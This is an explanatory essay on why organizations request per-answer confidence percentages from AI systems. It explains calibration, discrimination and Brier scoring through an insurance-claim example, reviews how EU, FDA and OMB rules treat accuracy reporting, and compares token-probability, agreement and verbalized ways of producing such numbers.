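# Why organizations ask for confidence numbers from AI even when the numbers mean little

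## What a confidence number claims

A confidence number is a figure, usually a percentage, shown beside an AI system's answer that people read as the chance that the answer is correct. Software now attaches these numbers to many routine decisions, such as which department should handle a message or whether a contract contains a termination clause. Some of these numbers help people judge which answers to trust, but organizations often ask for numbers that carry no such information. Several of the long-established methods for telling the two kinds apart come from meteorologists, who needed a fair way to score a forecast like "70% chance of rain".

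A claims handler at an insurance company might open a file about a flooded kitchen and see forty pages of letters, photographs and invoices next to a language model's summary. The summary makes about twenty statements, including that a pipe burst on 3 March, that the policy was in force, and that the repair estimate is £8,200. The label "87% confident" appears below the summary.

The 87% could be the chance that all twenty statements are true, the share of statements that are true, the chance that a senior handler would approve the summary, or the chance that the payment will turn out right. These are very different claims. If each statement independently has an 87% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is $0.87^{20}$, about 6%. For the whole summary to have an 87% chance of containing no error, each statement would need about a 99.3% chance of being true. Errors in a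 real summary may cluster, which would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

Suppose the insurer settles on "every statement matches the file". This summary either meets that test or fails it, so the 87% must describe a group of summaries that includes this one. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain that a finite amount of data yields averages over groups, never the probability of a single case, and that the choice of group can change the answer a great deal. They retell a puzzle about a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Alfred was one of the spectators, which gives a 99% chance that he didn't pay. But he is also a former Boy Scout, and 9 of the 10 former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, which makes the chance 10%. He is Canadian too, and two of the three Canadians paid, which makes it 33%. Nobody has data on Canadian former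 Boy Scouts, because Alfred is the only one. The kitchen claim also belongs to several groups, since it is a water-damage claim, a claim with scanned invoices and a claim under £10,000, and the model's record may differ across all three.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it trouble every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions for large numbers of people. If two models disagree about many people, those people form a group whose outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong. That helps an insurer choose between models, but it doesn't give the handler a single correct number for the kitchen.

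Readers who don't know which group of cases a percentage refers to tend to assume one. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that rain follows on 3 in 10 days like today. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. People disagreed even though rain is easier to define than a correct summary.

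Finally, somebody has to have counted. That means collecting past summaries that carried figures near 87%, checking them against their files, and finding that about 87 in 100 were correct. Nothing in the ordinary working of a language model does this. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by choosing one token after another. For an answer made of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps, where each step depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens already written:

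$$P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

A language model's token probabilities measure how likely it is to produce a particular wording. "A pipe burst on 3 March" and "On 3 March a pipe burst" will generally have different probabilities, although one can't be true without the other. A confidence figure such as 87% may come from these token probabilities, or it may be verbalized confidence, a figure the model wrote because the prompt asked for one. Either way, only a comparison with outcomes can show whether the figure means anything.

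### Scoring the numbers

Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. Writing $C$ for the confidence number, a system is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that it gives. Answers marked 90% are then right nine times in ten. The usual summary of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

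$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and it comes out too high when bins contain few answers. A larger problem is that a system would have an ECE of zero if it attached its own average accuracy to every answer. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, call such a score "perfectly calibrated, but barely informative".

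That system lacks discrimination, the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence numbers than wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

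The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about weather forecasters who learned to play the scoring system instead of forecasting the weather, and wanted a score that gave them no reason to. The algebra is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is $q$ and announces $p$. The expected score is

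$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. A score with this feature, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected result, is a proper scoring rule. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. Some recent papers on AI still use it, which is worth knowing before comparing two published scores.)

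### Three systems with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical systems, called Flat-80, Flat-95 and Two-level, each summarize 100 claims and get 80 right. Flat-80 shows 80% confidence on every summary, and Flat-95 shows 95%. Two-level shows 95% on 60 summaries, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% on the other 40, of which 23 are right.

| System | Confidence shown | Right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
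| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat-80 | 80% on all 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Two-level | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 57 + 23 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.126 |
| Flat-95 | 95% on all 100 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.183 |

The Brier score for Flat-80 is $(80 \times 0.2^2 + 20 \times 0.8^2)/100 = 0.16$. The score for Flat-95 is $(80 \times 0.05^2 + 20 \times 0.95^2)/100 = 0.1825$. For Two-level, the 60 high-confidence summaries contribute 2.85 to the total and the other 40 contribute 9.775, so the score is $(2.85 + 9.775)/100 \approx 0.126$.

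Flat-80 and Two-level are both perfectly calibrated, so both have an ECE of zero, but a handler could tell them apart within a day. A handler with time to recheck 40 of the 100 summaries would, using Two-level, choose the 40 marked 57.5% and find 17 of the 20 bad ones. With Flat-80, the handler could only choose at random and would find 8 on average.

A decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the differences come from. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, sets it out along with several relatives. Group the answers by the confidence $f_k$ they received. Let $n_k$ be the number in each group, $o_k$ the share of them that were right, and $\bar{o}$ the share right overall. Then

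$$\text{BS} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2$$

The first term depends only on how often the system is right, and it is 0.16 for all three systems. The second term penalizes miscalibration, and it is 0.0225 for Flat-95 and zero for the others. The last term credits a system for sorting its answers into groups with different success rates, and it is about 0.034 for Two-level and zero for both flat systems.

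Brier scores from different sets of cases can't be compared directly, because the opening term depends on how common the outcome is. Yates imagines two doctors predicting which patients have a disease. Doctor A scores 0.13 and Doctor B scores 0.23, where lower is better, but only 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's. Predicting 10% for every one of A's patients would have scored 0.09, which is better than A did. Predicting 45% for every one of B's patients would have scored about 0.248, which is slightly worse than B did. For the same reason, a vendor's Brier score on easy documents can't be compared directly with scores on harder ones.

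### Five ways the number can fail

Nobody has stated what event the confidence number on the claims screen refers to, so there is a problem before any scoring begins. This is usual for long answers. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that a single score for a long text can mean "x% sure that it is entirely correct" or "entirely sure that it is x% correct". A legal memo adds a further problem, since it can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one case that decides the matter. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, list ways researchers have reduced long answers to right or wrong. Some set a pass mark on a partial-credit scale, some check whether the text contains an expected phrase, and some break the text into small facts and check each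 one. Each method defines a different event, and a system could be well calibrated for one and badly calibrated for another.

A confidence number is meaningless until someone specifies the event it refers to, because until then no outcome could count against it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by having the model split its answer into separately checkable claims and give a confidence number for each. A handler might then see 97% beside the repair estimate and 60% beside the date of the burst pipe. The method still doesn't cover omissions, since a fact missing from the answer gets no number.

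Confidence numbers for short answers can also lack a stated event. Everyone knows what a correct answer would be, but the figure labelled "confidence" may not be the probability that the answer is correct. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited two models that choose among options supplied by the user, and found three formulas for "confidence". One is the probability of the top option, one rescales that probability so that an even split among the options gives zero, and one measures how concentrated the whole distribution is. With five options, 0.87 on the top one and the rest spread evenly, the formulas give 87%, 84% and 65% respectively. Calibration refers only to the first kind of figure. Documentation can tell buyers which formula is used, but only if they read it.

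A confidence number can also refer to a clearly defined event without anyone having counted how often that event occurs. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public technical reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave calibration results. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. An unchecked number may be excellent, but the buyer can't know that without checking it.

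The more exact the number has to be, the more cases someone has to check. The standard error of a success rate $\theta$ measured over $n$ cases is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. If a reviewer checks 100 summaries marked 87% and finds 87 correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94%. Narrowing that range to two points either way takes about 1,100 summaries. An insurer that has checked 100 can justify saying "somewhere in the eighties", but not a figure as precise as 87%.

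Often somebody has checked the confidence numbers, but on different cases from the ones they are now used for. Brom and Weigang tested the effect of this with Jev, a commercial model. They used English requests to choose a cutoff above which Jev's answers should be right 95% of the time, then applied it in 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). Jev's answers above the cutoff met the 95% target in 8 of them. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to make Jev miss a target it had met on clean text. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) suggests one likely reason. Models in that study were overconfident on all three datasets, but by quite different amounts, so a correction fitted on one dataset tended to work on another only where the overconfidence was similar.

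A single average can also conceal the mismatch. Suppose Flat-80's 80 correct summaries consist of 45 out of 50 motor claims and 35 out of 50 household claims. Its ECE is still zero, but it is overconfident by ten points on household claims, which include the flooded kitchen. The fix is to count again on the insurer's own files, separately for the groups that matter, though someone has to pay for a new count whenever the files change.

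Miscalibration is often the easiest fault to fix, though it looks like the most serious. If Two-level showed 99% instead of 95%, and 90% instead of 57.5%, its ECE would rise from zero to about 0.15, the same as Flat-95's, and its Brier score would rise to 0.169, worse than Flat-80's. It would be a poor system by both measures, but its AUROC would still be 0.78. Anyone with a record of outcomes could see that "90%" had meant 57.5% and correct the labels, which would return the Brier score to 0.126. Yates describes a more extreme case, an analyst who forecasts 0%, 20% or 40% before every rise in the stock market and 10%, 30% or 50% before every fall. The forecasts are absurd at face value, but someone who noticed the pattern could use them to tell rises from falls and make a lot of money.

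Engineers usually fit a smooth correction instead of relabelling by hand. The standard one, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 moves extreme probabilities toward the middle, and the engineer chooses $T$ using cases whose outcomes are known. Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, and Brom and Weigang found that about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option. Temperature scaling can't rank those answers by confidence, because rounding has removed any differences between them.

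Some confidence numbers, such as Flat-95's, don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Relabelling Flat-95 as Flat-80 lowers the Brier score from 0.183 to 0.160, but relabelling can't lower it any further. Yates shows that a forecaster who always gives the same figure does best by giving the overall success rate. Brier had already warned that good agreement between stated and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful forecasts are, since their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives figures away from the middle.

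Flat-80's number is accurate for the system as a whole, since about four in five of its summaries are right, but it contains nothing specific to any one summary. The insurer could print it once in the manual, where it would help with staffing and with deciding whether to use the system at all. Printed beside the kitchen claim, the same 80% looks like an assessment of that claim. Recalculating the existing numbers won't make it one, so the insurer needs another signal that differs between good summaries and bad ones, such as a second model's answer or a check of each amount against the invoices.

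## Who asks for the number and what the rules require

The insurer with the flooded-kitchen claim could stop showing the 87% or pay somebody to check such figures against outcomes. Some buyers reportedly do neither, and ask for the number even after hearing that it doesn't measure anything. The most direct account comes from an anonymous user, JustTesting, in an undated exchange on the discussion site Lemmy. JustTesting's colleagues adapted language models for particular clients, who asked for confidence scores. The colleagues replied that they could add a score but that it wouldn't reflect any real certainty. The clients answered, "that's fine, we want it anyways".

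This is a second-hand anecdote. JustTesting didn't work on the projects, didn't name the clients or say how many there were, and plainly thinks little of language models. The account also leaves out the clients' reasons. A client who planned to check the scores against outcomes later would have given the same reply as one who just wanted something on the screen.

The warning was probably too strong. The colleagues argued that a model has no measure of confidence beyond the likelihood of the next token, but those likelihoods can still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. So these clients accepted a number that might have been informative, though nobody had checked.

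Unless, an Amsterdam company that sells AI software to regulated businesses, makes a broader claim in *Confidence percentages are theater* (2026), writing that the number is on the screen "because everyone expects it to be there". The essay compares it to the confidence column that product teams fill in when they rank their own projects, which would make the habit older than language models. The essay offers no data, and Unless has a commercial reason to call the percentages a habit because it sells a product that shows sources instead.

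Tenders would be better evidence, since a buyer has to write down what it wants. In one real example, E&I Cooperative Services, a purchasing cooperative for more than 6,000 American schools, universities and teaching hospitals, asked suppliers for bids in its *Request for Proposal Generative AI Solutions* (2025). It listed fifteen functions, from tutoring to autonomous agents, and eight optional extras, including "empathetic, tone-aware conversations", but neither list included a confidence score for each answer. E&I did want "reliable and consistent AI performance", but didn't say how it would measure this. Bidders also had to answer an online questionnaire, which may have asked for more.

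None of this evidence measures how common the request is. To find out, someone would have to sample tenders and count those that require a score for each output. They would also need interviews, because a tender can show that a buyer wants a score but not whether anyone told the buyer what the score was worth.

### Accuracy of the system, confidence in the answer

When regulators ask for accuracy figures, they nearly always want system-level accuracy, the share of test cases that the whole system gets right. A buyer in a regulated industry might still say they want a confidence number because the law requires it.

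There is a mathematical link between that share and the confidence numbers on single answers. If the confidence numbers $C$ are calibrated, their average equals the system's accuracy:

$$E[C] = P(\text{correct})$$

Confidence numbers don't help anyone judge accuracy until somebody has checked their calibration. The hypothetical system Flat-95, for example, prints 95% beside every answer but gets only 80% right. A vendor with a duty to report accuracy therefore still has to test its system, even if it prints a percentage beside every answer.

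Four official texts show how regulators and government buyers handle the distinction. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's rules on what suppliers of "high-risk" systems must tell their customers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains recommendations for companies that want to sell AI devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers software that advises health professionals. Memorandum M-26-04 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets rules for federal agencies buying language models.

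| Text | Force | Performance of the system | Number beside each answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required in the instructions for use | Not mentioned |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Nonbinding draft | Recommended, with confidence intervals | Optional; companies should explain any extra metric they show |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Nonbinding | Not among the four legal criteria | Not among the four legal criteria |
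| OMB M-26-04 | Binding on federal agencies until December 2027, unless OMB extends it | Agencies must request model, system or data cards and may request benchmark scores | Not mentioned |

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 covers what a provider (the company that supplies a system) must tell a deployer (the organization that uses it). The instructions for use, which can all go in a manual, must give the accuracy level the provider established in testing, the metrics behind it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. For the accuracy level, Article 13 refers to Article 15, which sets out the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people.

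Some of the wording is broad enough that a reader could take it to include a confidence number. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, and a provider could offer a confidence number as one of those features. The instructions must also describe the technical measures that help people interpret the output as part of human oversight (Article 14).

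Providing a confidence number would be risky if nobody had checked it. Article 13 also requires the information in the instructions to be correct. A provider would have no basis for describing an unchecked 87% as the chance that the answer is right, and deployers who believed that description would interpret the output less accurately than they would without the number.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. The amendments did not change the text of Articles 13 and 15 but added exceptions. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 for some AI products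 where existing product law protects people at least as well. And if a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can usually keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

Article 13 doesn't bind anyone yet and wouldn't require a confidence number if it did, so a company that asks for one in 2026 isn't doing so because the article requires it. The company might still be preparing for Article 13. A buyer about to sign a five-year contract has good reason to think about 2027, and may not have read the article closely enough to see that it doesn't require the number.

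### The FDA's guidance

FDA published its draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. It was still a draft when Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device center, told a conference that the center planned to finalize it, MedTech Dive reported. FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its agenda for device guidance. The final version still wouldn't be law, since FDA guidance only makes recommendations.

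The word "confidence" is common in the draft, but it mostly refers to confidence intervals. Suppose a company tests a device on 5,000 patients who have a disease, and the device detects it in 84% of them. Another 5,000 patients would give a slightly different figure, so the company reports a range, here about 83% to 85%. The usual "95%" means that the method produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. It describes how well the company has measured the device, and reading it as a 95% chance that the device is right about a particular patient would be a serious mistake.

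Other wording comes closer to a request for a confidence number. FDA recommends that a company's public summary of its device include "a description of the statistical confidence level of predictions", along with other measures of uncertainty, "as applicable". The company writes this summary once for the whole device, so a general account of how uncertain the predictions are would fit the wording, without a percentage beside every result. The phrase "as applicable" also means that a company can omit the description if its device has nothing of the kind to describe.

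The draft does allow for devices that show numeric scores. FDA recommends that the labeling explain any metric that adds context to the output, and that the technical file explain any calibration. For a device that gives a continuous risk score, FDA suggests calibration plots to test calibration and receiver operating characteristic curves to test discrimination.

In an appendix on transparency, FDA warns that tools meant to explain a model can "significantly mislead users" if companies don't design them well and test them with the people who will use them. The warning is about explanations and visualizations in general, but a percentage beside a diagnosis could mislead users in the same way. In another appendix, on usability, FDA recommends that companies show that users can find information and apply it in real clinical decisions. For complex devices, it suggests a clinical study that records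 how people interpreted the outputs and what they did next. Even a calibrated confidence number could fall short of that standard if doctors misread it.

The FDA closes the draft with an invented example, a program that screens electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for "Disease X". The program gives one of three outputs instead of a percentage: the disease is present and the patient needs further evaluation, the disease is unlikely but the doctor should use judgment, or the recording is too poor to analyze. The performance figures appear in the public summary instead, and come from a made-up study of 25,000 patients, 5,000 of whom have the disease.

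| | Has Disease X | Doesn't have it | Total | Program was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program says "present" | 4,200 | 3,400 | 7,600 | 55.3% |
| Program says "not likely" | 800 | 16,600 | 17,400 | 95.4% |

A hospital could easily turn this into a confidence number by printing "55% confident" beside every positive result and "95% confident" beside every negative one. These numbers would have some merit, because they come from actual counts, are calibrated for patients like those in the study, and discriminate fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.80. But every patient with a positive result would get the same 55%, so the number couldn't help a doctor decide which of two such patients to see first.

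The numbers would also go wrong in a different hospital. The share of positive results that are right depends on how common the disease is among the people tested, $\pi$, as well as on the sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program detects) and the specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears):

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

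In FDA's example the sensitivity is 84%, the specificity is 83% and the prevalence $\pi$ is 20%, so the formula gives 55%. If a clinic used the same program on patients of whom only 5% had the disease, the formula would give about 21%. The program would detect sick patients and clear healthy ones as well as before, but "55% confident" would be far too high.

FDA also recommends reporting performance by subgroup, which is about as close as system-level reporting gets to the individual case. In the invented study, a positive result is right 52.7% of the time for patients aged 80 or over, and 57.9% of the time at hospital D. An 82-year-old patient at hospital D belongs to both groups. Neither figure is that patient's own probability, for the same reason that nobody could settle the probability that Alfred had paid for the rodeo.

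FDA's guidance on clinical decision support covers whether software counts as a medical device at all. FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version published three weeks earlier. Under US law, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms, and it must work from medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations.

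A confidence number alone seems unlikely to help a developer meet the requirement for independent review. A doctor can review a blood pressure reading or a clinical guideline and disagree with how the software interpreted it, but "87% confident" gives the doctor nothing to review. If anything, it encourages the doctor to rely on the software, which the criterion is meant to prevent.

The FDA guidance also describes software whose output buyers could easily confuse with a confidence number. The software predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if it meets the other criteria, though it still oversees software that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. A 30% risk is the program's answer about the patient, and a confidence number would be a statement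 about that answer. It's hard to say what "30% risk, 87% confident" would mean, since no single outcome can make a 30% risk correct or incorrect.

### Buying language models for the US government

Of the four texts, only OMB's memorandum was written specifically for language models, and it comes closest to regulating what a model writes in each answer. Federal contracts must require models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A figure in a manual can't meet that requirement, because the model has to acknowledge uncertainty when the information is poor.

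A summary doesn't need a number to express uncertainty, and words would often work better. Suppose the kitchen file contained two invoices for the same repair, one for £8,200 and one for £9,600. A summary with both amounts and a note that they conflict would acknowledge the uncertainty and show the handler where to look. "72% confident" might reflect the same conflict, but the handler would have to guess at it, and "95% confident" would hide it.

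OMB relies on documents for evidence that a model behaves this way. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and summary cards on the model, system or data, which often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more can ask how the vendor has instructed the model to respond when information is incomplete, which product features make it cite its sources, and how its benchmark results on ambiguous questions compare with those on straightforward ones. The benchmark comparison makes sense for a buyer worried about overconfidence, but it still measures the whole system.

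Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves. The objection applies to any benchmark score that an agency accepts without repeating the test. An agency that distrusted such scores might well prefer a confidence number that its own staff could see on every answer, but that number would usually come from the same vendor, with less testing behind it.

The memorandum also gives vendors a financial reason to show uncertainty. OMB tells agencies to treat the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. In a dispute, a vendor could easily point to a percentage on every answer. That would be poor evidence of compliance, since a system like Flat-95 does the same without ever indicating that some answers are less reliable than others.

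### From a duty to report to a number on the screen

These rules may create some of the demand for confidence numbers. When an organization must document accuracy, help staff interpret outputs, or have a model acknowledge uncertainty, someone in compliance might write this as a requirement such as "system must show confidence". A developer might then read a duty to measure the system as a request for a score on every answer.

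One undated marketing page from a vendor offers a little evidence for this. VCCL's *EU AI Act Article 13* matches the company's product to the article and lists "confidence/trace status for oversight workflows" among its features. Such a status may help a reviewer, but Article 13 doesn't explicitly require it, and it couldn't replace the tested accuracy level that the article does require. The page shows what the vendor thinks will sell, which may or may not be what its customers requested.

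People who read the rules carefully don't seem to confuse measured accuracy with per-answer scores. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, sorts the Article 13 duties into general information and information about the particular model. It puts expected accuracy and its metrics in the second group, as test results that belong in the instructions for use. If the hypothesis is right, the confusion probably arises later, among people who work from a summary of the rules.

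The evidence from buyers doesn't support the hypothesis. In JustTesting's account, its clients didn't mention a regulation. E&I's lists include neither a confidence score nor a measured accuracy figure, so they don't show one turning into the other. The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly, because the EU duties haven't started and OMB's memorandum dates only from December 2025, whereas Unless describes the habit as old.

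The hypothesis that reporting duties drive the demand is plausible, but so far only one marketing page supports it. Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. If the hypothesis is right, tenders that require a score should tend to cite a regulation near the requirement, and such tenders should be more common in medicine and government than in retail. European requests should increase as December 2027 approaches. The most telling evidence would be buyers losing interest in the score once they receive a properly tested accuracy figure. If they keep asking for the score, as JustTesting's clients did after their warning, something other than the reporting duty is behind the request.

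Some vendors supply the number, as with the models that Brom and Weigang audited. The company Unless declines to, and instead measures accuracy on control questions with known answers, which is the kind of test that Article 13 calls for. It also records the time, the model, the steps taken and the source cited for each decision, so that a reviewer can look up why the system answered as it did. The company grants that a percentage is useful if it has held up across a few thousand scored questions. But it objects that a tested percentage and an invented one look identical on the screen, and that buyers almost never ask which they have.

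## How a language model produces a confidence number

A vendor that wants to show a percentage beside the kitchen summary has three main ways to get it. It can read the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, run the model several times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to write a number. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer because each measures something different.

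| Source | What goes in | What the software computes | Extra cost | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | One answer and the probability of each token in it | A product or an average | Almost none, if the supplier releases the probabilities | How likely the model was to produce that wording |
| Agreement | The same question, several times | The share of answers that match | A full run for every additional answer, plus the work of matching them | How consistently the model gives the same answer |
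| Verbalized confidence | A request for a number | Nothing further, since the model writes the number as text | A few more tokens | Partly whether the answer is right, and partly whether the model will stand by it |

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the whole answer is a single token. If the insurer asks "Was the policy in force? Answer A for yes or B for no", a probability of 0.9 on A can serve as a confidence number.

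Longer answers force a choice. Suppose the sentence about the burst pipe has twelve tokens, and the model gave eleven of them a probability of 0.99 and the date a probability of 0.4. Multiplying all twelve gives 36%. Multiplying penalizes long answers, so many developers take the geometric mean instead:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

That gives 92%, although the only token the claims handler cares about had a probability of 0.4. Even the 0.4 is hard to interpret, because the model may have split the probability between two different dates or only between two ways of writing the same date, such as "3 March" and "March 3".

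A high token probability can also reflect common wording instead of truth. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word fits the words before it and so could get a high probability, but the sentence is false. Some software displays these probabilities to people who may not know this. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an auditing tool for non-specialists. The tool colors each token by its probability, with dark green for "very high" confidence (0.8 or above), so a fluent but false sentence could appear almost entirely green.

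Token probabilities still carry information about correctness, especially for short answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that they separated right from wrong multiple-choice answers better than stated confidence did in four models that answered without reasoning first. The advantage disappeared in models that write out their reasoning. By the time such a model writes "B", it may have produced a page of argument leading to B, and the probability of that token is weak evidence of whether the argument was sound.

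### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The simplest agreement score is the share of $M$ extra answers $\hat{Y}_i$ that match the original answer $\tilde{Y}$:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

If the insurer asks for the date of the burst pipe ten more times and eight answers match the first, the score is 80%. Xiong and colleagues also tried rewording the question each time or adding a misleading hint to see whether the answer changed.

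Somebody has to decide which answers match. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used a second language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count as one answer. This removes the problem of wording. The probability of a meaning $k$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts $z$ that express it, and repeated sampling estimates that sum without anyone having to list the texts:

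$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, \text{meaning}(z) = k} P(z \mid x)$$

Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree takes several full runs of the model, and the estimate is still rough. If the true agreement rate is 80%, ten runs give a standard error of about 13 points, and halving that error takes forty runs. A summary with twenty statements takes even more computation, because no two summaries will match as a whole and the software has to compare them statement by statement.

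Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If the plumber's invoice gives the wrong date, all ten answers may repeat it, giving a score of 100%. Published results can also make the method look better than it is. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a ten-answer score separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but it counts how many of the ten matched the known correct answer, so an insurer that didn't already have that answer couldn't calculate the score.

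Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why consistency would be related to accuracy in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The model would predict its training text better if it lowered the 70%, so training should remove the gap, provided the adjustment is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes this harder because the answer depends on text that the model hasn't written yet.

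The experiments fit the explanation. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Models with further training to follow instructions, the kind most organizations buy, weren't reliably calibrated either.

### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence needs only an extra line in the prompt, such as "give your confidence from 0 to 100". The model then writes "90" the same way it writes any other token.

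The prompt's wording also determines what the number refers to. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to estimate the chance of solving a problem and forbids it to solve the problem. Other prompts request the number after the model has answered, or show the model the answer in a new conversation and request the probability that it is correct. Someone who sees only "90%" on a screen cannot tell which question the model received.

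In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four other models. The models' stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and their accuracy was much lower. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. Newer models vary more, but Kumaran had to set aside the numeric scores of one 2026 model, Gemma 4 31B, on one benchmark because more than 98% of them were 100.

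Buyers of closed models often get only the verbalized kind, because these models run on their makers' servers and customers see only what the makers choose to return. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, and that Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but no longer did at 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's models still returned them at GPT-5.4, the newest that Hsiao tested. Customers can measure agreement on any of these models by paying for extra runs, or ask the model for a number at almost no cost.

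### What happens inside the model

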